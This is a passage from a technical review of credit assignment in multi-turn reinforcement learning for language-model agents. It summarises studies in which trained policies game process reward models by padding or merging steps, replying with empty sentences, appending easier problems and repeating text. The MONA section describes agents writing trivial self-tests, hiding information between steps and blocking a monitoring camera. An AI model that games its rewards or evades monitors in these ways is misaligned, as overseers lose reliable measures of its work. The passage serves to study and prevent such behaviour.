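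The second result shows that a text log may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a web agent has to submit a form. Half the time the page is out of date, and the agent refreshes it before submitting. Otherwise, it submits directly. The agent can see from a screenshot whether the page is out of date, but the log contains only text, which is identical in both cases. Every attempt succeeds.

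Either of two websites could have produced this log. The first rejects forms submitted from an out-of-date page, and refreshing is always harmless. The second accepts those forms, but refreshing a current page deletes what the agent has typed. The table shows the reward each action would earn. The log contains only the results of refreshing an out-of-date page and submitting directly from a current one.

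| Website | Out of date: refresh / submit directly | Current: refresh / submit directly | Average effect of refreshing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | +½ |
| Second | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | −½ |

On the first website, refreshing gains a point when the page is out of date and makes no difference otherwise, so its average effect is +½. On the second, refreshing makes no difference when the page is out of date and loses a point otherwise, so its average effect is −½. The logged actions and rewards are the same for both websites, so no calculation on the log can tell them apart, and more logs from the same policy wouldn't help. A judge that reads the log has the same problem unless it has other information about how the website works. Restoring both kinds of page and trying the other action would show which website it is.

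The example depends on the agent seeing something that the log omits. If the log contains the agent's complete input, its choice between actions is random given that input. Comparing outcomes then works if the agent tries both actions often enough in matching situations. GiGPO matches turns only by their current observation, so the comparison can still be misleading if earlier history affects both the agent's choice and its chance of success.

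Restored states don't make a learned estimator exact either. Ma and colleagues checked FACTOR's credits against an independent estimate that used more samples. The two estimates agreed 84% of the time on whether an action helped or hurt. Agreement rose from 77% early in training to 89% late in training. Both estimates are noisy, so some disagreements may not be FACTOR's errors.

### What multi-turn training improves

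Accurate credit for each turn would be most useful if ordinary training did not improve individual decisions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* by comparing Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO training. They gave both versions the same intermediate states and sampled 16 next actions from each. On FrozenLake, a grid navigation puzzle, they could calculate the exact value of every action, assuming perfect play afterwards. In a programming task, they scored each step by the share of unit tests the code passed.

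| States where the trained model's actions were better | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled states | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| States just after an inserted error | 65.7% | 67.3% |

Training mainly helped the agent recover from mistakes and perform better late in an attempt. When the agent continued from the same error states before and after training, its success rate rose from 38.6% to 51.3% in FrozenLake and from 22.9% to 38.5% in programming.

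These skills help only when the agent has enough turns to use them. With all 70 turns available on FrozenLake, training raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded from 61.6% to 72.4%. With a quarter of the turns, that chance fell slightly after training, from 30.3% to 28.7%.

The apparent weakness on individual steps may come partly from how those steps are measured. An action that is best when followed by perfect play may not be best for an agent that often makes mistakes, and a programming step that gathers useful information may not immediately make more tests pass.

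Zhu and colleagues then tried assigning credit to individual turns. On FrozenLake, both GiGPO and rewards based on the exact action values made the agent more reliable when it had few turns. With a quarter of the turns, GiGPO scored 38.4% and GRPO 28.7%. On BFCL, where nobody can calculate exact step values, GiGPO scored 3.4% and GRPO 2.5%. The benefit also depended on the model. With the 8-billion-parameter version and all 70 turns, GiGPO scored 71.5% on FrozenLake, below GRPO's 78.0%.

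A simpler change achieved much of the same improvement. The researchers varied the number of turns the agent was allowed during training and told it how many it had left. With a quarter of the turns, this raised GRPO's score from 28.7% to 37.6%, almost as high as GiGPO's, without assigning credit to particular turns. A gain from turn-level credit therefore doesn't show that credit was the only obstacle.

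### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would need tasks with environments that researchers can restore, so that they can measure the credit of each turn instead of inferring it from visible progress. It would compare four versions of training:

1. Every turn gets an equal share.
2. Each turn gets its measured credit.
3. Each attempt keeps its measured credits but assigns them to random turns.
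4. Only turns with visible progress get credit.

All four versions would use the same total absolute credit per attempt. They would start from shared attempts, as in the coverage study, and then each would continue through full training separately. The researchers would repeat the comparison with short and long chains of necessary calls, and with checkers that expose different shares of the chain. They would judge every version by its success on new tasks.

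Comparing the second version with the third would show whether location matters, and comparing it with the first would show whether measured credit beats the simple default. Measured credit could outperform the third version but not the first if concentrating credit hurts as much as placing it correctly helps.

The number of seeds matters as much as the design. In the 32-seed ToolACE comparison, the difference between two methods had a standard deviation of about 0.04 across seeds. With that much variation, detecting a two-point benefit with 80% probability takes about 30 seeds, ten times as many as the FACTOR study used. Full training may vary more than a single update and so need more seeds.

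The comparison should also give equal spreading the extra resources used to measure credit. FACTOR needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as the method it built on. Ma and colleagues gave that method extra training to match FACTOR's computing time, but did not match its number of interactions. A fifth version with equal credit and 3.5 times as many ordinary attempts would show whether locating credit is better than collecting more experience.

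## Do trained policies exploit the intermediate signals?

Trained policies do exploit step and turn scores, as researchers have documented in mathematics, video editing and other tasks. The usual sign is that the training score keeps rising while the true outcome falls or stays near zero. How the policy raises the score depends largely on how the training algorithm combines the scores of many steps.

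### Sums reward thinking without solving

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025; a different team from GraphGPO's) trained a process reward model on human judgments of mathematical steps, then used its scores to train three Qwen2.5 models. The table shows one attempt from that training, with three steps of thinking about the problem followed by a solution that contains mistakes.

| Step | Score | Credit as a sum | Credit as a minimum |
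|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Under the usual rule, a step's credit is the sum of the scores from that step to the end. This makes the three thinking steps more likely and every solution step less likely, including the two that scored well. If the attempt had stopped after the third step with the same scores, its total would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54.

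The model learned this shortcut and wrote about problems without solving them. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum, in a method called PURE. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score in an attempt of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

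$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

The last column of the table shows that the failed attempt now makes its thinking steps less likely, as a wrong final answer would. Padding also no longer raises the reward, because twenty filler steps that each score 0.9 add up to 18 points, but their minimum is still 0.9. In practice, PURE uses a softened minimum that weights each score $r_i$ in proportion to $e^{-r_i/T}$. At the temperature used in training, $T=0.1$, the worst step in the table gets about 82% of the weight.

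The minimum requires almost no extra computation, but it only delayed the exploitation. Stopping after the third step would raise this attempt's minimum from −0.70 to 0.75, so an answer with nothing to criticize still scores well. When process scores were the only reward, training on the minimum went well for over 200 training steps. At step 270, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the process reward rose. The model had learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right, so its rating of such an opening could not reflect the missing solution. Every run that relied only on process scores eventually had this problem.

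A third shortcut came from the baseline. In one version, the researchers subtracted the average step score of the other attempts from every step. If that average is 0.2 and an attempt's scores total 0.6, the credit at its first step is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 if it has one step, 0 if it has three, and −0.6 if it has six. The model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step. The researchers fixed this by spreading the baseline over tokens, using the maximum response length instead of the number of steps.

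### Mixing in some verified answers

To prevent the collapse at step 270, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues kept the minimum and supplied known answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. Training then remained stable. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Process scores only | Verified answers only | Process scores and 10% verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
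| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The "verified answers only" runs had known answers for all the problems, and the combination did better with a tenth as many. It also learned faster. On one benchmark, the runs with process scores reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps.

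The combination's largest gain over verified answers, 5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is less impressive than it looks because 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The other two models also improve, but by less. The researchers also report the best saved version from each run. For the runs with process scores alone, this means choosing a version from before the exploitation began, which requires a way to measure true accuracy.

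### A single empty sentence

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested whether two published process reward models could guide training without verified answers. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

| Scorer | Reward for an attempt | Reward after training | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Score of the last step | Above 0.8, from about 0.1 | 3–4% at its peak |
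| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Lowest score of any step | 1.0 within 100 steps | 0% |

With the Qwen scorer, which takes the minimum score over steps, the policy always replied with the same sentence, announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so its minimum score is perfect. If a real solution has ten steps and each has a 95% chance of passing, all ten pass only 60% of the time. The result supports PURE's finding that taking the minimum isn't enough on its own.

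When trained with the Skywork scorer, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To measure how much of the increase in reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward rose from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, but fell to 0.472 after rewording. The wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Accuracy was too low for correct solutions to explain most of the other 57%.

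In separate tests on fixed solutions, rewording hardly changed the scores from the 7-billion-parameter versions of both scorers (−0.02 and −0.01 on average). When the researchers changed the numbers in a question so that the solution no longer fitted it, the average score fell by 0.85 with the Qwen scorer but by only 0.45 with Skywork. A scorer can therefore look robust to style changes in existing text and still reward style once a policy trains against it.

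The AIME problems in this experiment were far too hard for the small policy, so it could rarely earn reward by solving them. A stronger policy might have become better at mathematics before finding the shortcuts, as PURE's policy did.

### Splitting steps and merging them

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used a scorer that marks each step right or wrong and then judges the whole solution. The paper compared several methods of turning these judgments into rewards, and two of these methods produced opposite distortions.

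The first reward combined the share of correct steps with the final verdict. For a solution with $k$ correct steps out of $n$ and a verdict $y$ of 0 or 1, it was

$$r=0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y$$

A failed solution with 19 steps, 4 of them wrong, gets a reward of 0.4 × 15/19 = 0.32. If the model splits the correct steps so that the solution has 39 steps, still with 4 wrong, the reward rises to 0.4 × 35/39 = 0.36. GRPO amplifies this small gain because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half the attempts in a group get 0.32 and the other half get 0.36, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had failed and half had succeeded.

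The policy learned to pad its solutions with extra steps. In one example, it solved a problem in 19 steps early in training but later took 39, splitting simple additions into several calculations. The training reward rose steadily, but this reward formula had the lowest test accuracy of those the researchers compared.

The second reward gave each step $+1/K$ if it was correct and $-1/K$ if it was wrong, where $K$ is the number of steps. A step's credit also included the rewards of later steps. In a ten-step solution whose only mistake is in the last step, the first step gets 0.8 before normalization and the last gets −0.1. If the model puts the same text inside a single pair of step markers, the scorer typically evaluates only the first part, marks it correct and gives the whole solution 1.0. Without a penalty on step counts, the policy learned to write one-step solutions.

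Dividing by length is sometimes useful, however. Without it, SWEET-RL's agent wrote shorter and shorter responses. The choice depends on whether the policy can change the divisor without doing the task better.

A third method, selective advantage, gave positive credit only to correct steps in successful solutions and negative credit only to wrong steps in failed ones. Without a step penalty, solutions grew longer here too. The scorer performed poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong. For example, a failed solution with 3 of its 10 steps marked wrong gets negative credit on 30% of them, while one with 1 of 40 marked wrong gets it on only 2.5%, so long failures receive little penalty. This method still had the highest accuracy in the researchers' comparison, 44.0% on three benchmarks, so a policy can exploit the signal to some extent and also really improve.

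### Inspecting footage until time runs out

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, studied agents that edit film trailers. The agents select shots, put them in order, choose where to cut, and add sound and transitions. A Gemini model scored every turn, and a different Gemini model scored the finished work where a program couldn't. The advantage of a turn was

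$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{out}}+\lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

The first term is the usual GRPO advantage for the outcome. The second compares the turn's score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn number.

With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, both rewards improved at first. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent inspected more footage and called more tools, but it often ran out of turns before delivering an edit. The table shows the final results for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on films it hadn't seen in training.

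| Training | Selecting shots | Choosing cuts | Sound and transitions | All tasks | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Process weight fixed | 0.482 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Process weight reduced to zero | 0.804 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

A score of 0.482 for selecting shots is about what an agent would get by choosing every shot on offer, which scores 0.478.

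The formula doesn't add up scores over turns, so longer attempts don't get a larger total. But comparing attempts within each turn can still discourage the agent from finishing. Suppose three of four attempts inspect another clip at turn 40 and score 1, while the fourth submits its edit and scores 0. The process advantage for submitting is −1.5, or −0.75 after weighting. Even if the submitted edit is the only success, its outcome advantage is +1.5, so the process term cancels half of the credit for finishing. If its result is only average, the agent learns not to submit. This example assumes that the judge scores inspection higher than submission, which would fit the agent's behaviour.

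As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 for 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next ten, and then trained on the outcome alone. On the three shorter types of task, the average score was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training, so the process scores brought almost no lasting benefit there. On sound and transitions, the longest tasks, the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293.

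The larger gain calls for some caution because the score for sound and transitions comes entirely from a model's judgment of the finished work. Each result also appears to come from a single training run, which the researchers evaluated four times. They chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, and another task might need a different schedule. The method still requires a judge to score every turn three times during the first part of training, and the resulting agent makes nearly twice as many tool calls as one trained on outcomes.

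The agent in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* that kept looking around and checking its inventory had developed a similar habit in response to a much simpler signal.

### Counting only the scores of successful attempts

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write a critique comparing two responses and then choose the better response. A model can choose correctly by guessing, and in tests of existing models, 20–30% of the correct choices came with flawed critiques. The paper therefore adds a process reward for critiques that resemble a human's.

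The researchers considered measuring this resemblance by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. A version of recall was the most accurate measure on 49 hand-labelled examples, at 93.9%, but they rejected it because they found that it tends to cause reward hacking. If the human made two points, a model that lists ten points including those two gets full recall. The researchers instead used the F1 score, which also takes into account the share of the model's points that match the human's. The list of ten gets an F1 score of 0.33, below the 0.5 needed for the reward, while a critique with three points including the same two gets 0.8.

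They also gated the process reward by the outcome:

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the choice is wrong}\\ 1+\lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the choice is right}\end{cases}$$

A badly formatted reply gets −1, and the weight $\lambda$ is at most 1. Both models trained this way did better than they did with outcome rewards alone. That comparison tests the whole reward, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

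When every attempt at a task fails, the gate prevents the model from learning from the better ones. Wang and colleagues accept this because wrong choices almost always came with wrong critiques in their data, but agents' failed attempts often contain useful turns. The model can also still exploit the signal in successful attempts, since a correct answer with a padded critique can earn more reward than a correct answer alone.

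Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers trained another model to predict the reward for outputs without them. This model gradually became less accurate as the policy changed if it was frozen, but stayed accurate if they kept training it on new outputs. This is direct evidence for retraining a scorer during reinforcement learning, though retraining requires a continuing supply of human-critiqued examples.

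### DeepSeek's objection in 2025

In January 2025, the DeepSeek-R1 report listed process reward models among its failed approaches. It said that using a model to score steps inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the scorer takes extra resources and complicates training. DeepSeek also found it difficult to define a step and to label steps reliably.

Later experiments support the warning about fixed scorers used alone. In all of PURE's process-only runs, the policy ended up exploiting the scorer, and the policies trained by Tiwari and colleagues learned shortcuts almost immediately. Liu, Xu and colleagues also report in their survey that process reward models may be severely hacked during reinforcement learning, perhaps because they are trained on too few step labels.

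The case for avoiding these models altogether has weakened. A small share of verified answers made PURE stable, and a temporary process reward helped on the longest video-editing tasks. Scorers have also changed. Rahman and colleagues compared three scorers, using only the final verdict of each as the reward. Training with the scorer that wrote out its reasons for each step produced an average accuracy of 41.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 34.0% for one that judged the steps without giving reasons and 33.5% for one that judged only the whole solution.

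DeepSeek's difficulty in defining a step also matters less for agents, whose work is already divided into turns. However, the later experiments used policies with at most 9 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the remedies would work in a training run as large as DeepSeek's.

### Runs without visible exploitation

The most successful run in *ScalePRM* used the scorer that writes out its reasons, took only its final verdict as the reward, and enforced strict formatting rules. It reached 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. With 16 attempts per problem instead of one, the averages were 45.2% and 41.4%, so the difference doesn't depend on a few lucky answers. Random rewards produced no improvement, so not just any reward would have worked on this model.

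Rahman and colleagues looked for exploitation fairly thoroughly. They tracked true accuracy during training, plotted the number of steps and read the model's solutions. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues monitored about 20 measurements, including response length and repetition. In their stable runs, true accuracy didn't fall as the process reward rose.

The studies of TARL, iStar and SWEET-RL, described earlier, provide weaker evidence. Success on new tasks rose in all three, so any exploitation didn't outweigh the benefit of the scores. But an agent can succeed more often and still waste turns on actions that the judge scores highly. To detect this, researchers would need to check whether turn scores rise in failed attempts, or whether successful attempts become longer without becoming more reliable.

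The length of a run also matters, because a 150-step run would have ended before either of the following failures. PURE's process-only training looked healthy for over 200 steps before it failed at step 270. In one *ScalePRM* experiment, training with a scorer that judged only whole solutions seemed to work until about step 400, then suddenly collapsed.

### Traces, RUDDER and hindsight credit

None of the experiments on eligibility traces, RUDDER or hindsight credit in earlier sections documents a policy that exploited the credit signal. The failures that look most like exploitation are the collapse of hindsight credit assignment on Breakout and the λ = 0.99 run in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. Errors in a classifier or critic may explain them, but neither policy was collecting extra reward.

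This fits the mathematics, since traces and hindsight credit add no reward and RUDDER corrects the total reward at the end of the episode. Synthetic returns lack such protection, but there is also no report of an agent collecting them repeatedly in the experiments described earlier.

The lack of reported exploitation is only moderate evidence that trained policies don't exploit the intermediate signals. Most of these methods were tested on games, where researchers compared the true scores. Severe exploitation would have produced a low score, but so would slow learning, and researchers seldom investigated why a particular run failed.

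### When the final reward is wrong

The final reward can cause failures that look like exploitation of step scores. When Cheng, Qiao and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a further experiment, training collapsed at step 365. They trace the collapse to the answer-checking program, which began to accept long, repetitive responses because they contained the correct answer. Training then reinforced the repetition.

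The collapse took only five updates, and a small calculation shows why it was so quick. The algorithm compared each attempt's final reward with the average of seven others. If one repetitive response is the only correct one, its outcome advantage is +1 and the others each get −0.14. The +1 applies to every token in the response, up to 8,192 of them, so training strongly reinforces the repeated text. When the researchers stopped rewarding responses that a repetition detector had flagged, the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed.

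*ScalePRM* describes a similar case. Before Rahman and colleagues introduced their formatting rules, the model attempted the given problem and then added a different problem that it could solve. The scorer judged the added problem and gave the solution a perfect final verdict. With the scorers that judged individual solution steps, training reward rose to 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy fell almost to zero. The scorer that judged only the whole solution had the same weakness, so the step judgments weren't the cause. Rahman and colleagues fixed the problem by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

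Rahman and colleagues also tried a final reward for matching the most common answer among 16 attempts. After 150 steps, the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. If all 16 attempts agree, each gets full reward, whether or not the answer is correct.

Better credit assignment can't prevent these failures. It can make them more likely, because a method that identifies the actions responsible for a reward does so even when the reward is undeserved.

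### MONA

*MONA*, or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), addresses this problem by stopping credit from passing back from later steps to earlier ones.

Suppose a programming agent writes tests in its first turn and code in its second. Its reward is the share of its own tests that the code passes. The code passes 60% of thorough tests and all trivial ones. If the agent writes trivial tests 10% of the time, its average reward is 0.64. Accurate credit assignment therefore gives trivial tests an advantage of +0.36 and thorough tests an advantage of −0.04, so the agent learns to write trivial tests.

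Ordinary reinforcement learning credits turn $t$ with all the rewards that follow. MONA replaces this sum with the turn's immediate reward and an approval score $a_t$:

$$G_t=\sum_{k\ge t}r_k\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad G_t^{\text{MONA}}=r_t+a_t$$

An overseer sets the approval by judging how useful the action is likely to be, without using its later results. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.8 and trivial tests 0.2, the average approval is 0.74. Trivial tests now have an advantage of −0.54, and the pass rate in the second turn can't change that. The agent still learns to write code that passes, but training doesn't reward it for writing itself easy tests.

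Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a programming task of this kind, on a loan-review task in which a model could pass hidden information between steps, and in a grid world where an agent could block the camera that monitored it. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned the undesirable multi-step strategies, and agents trained with MONA did not. The overseer only had to withhold approval from a strategy's first step when it saw no good reason for that step, even if it didn't recognize the strategy as exploitation.

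The drawback is that the agent can't learn useful long-term strategies from their results. If an unusual database query makes success much more likely but the overseer doesn't see why, the agent gets no credit for the query, even after it has worked a hundred times. MONA's performance therefore depends on the overseer's foresight, which learning from delayed rewards was supposed to make unnecessary.

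MONA's approval score also applies to individual turns. MONA removes the incentive to set up an exploit in one turn and collect the reward in a later one, but an agent can still learn to write a first turn that looks good to the overseer without being good.
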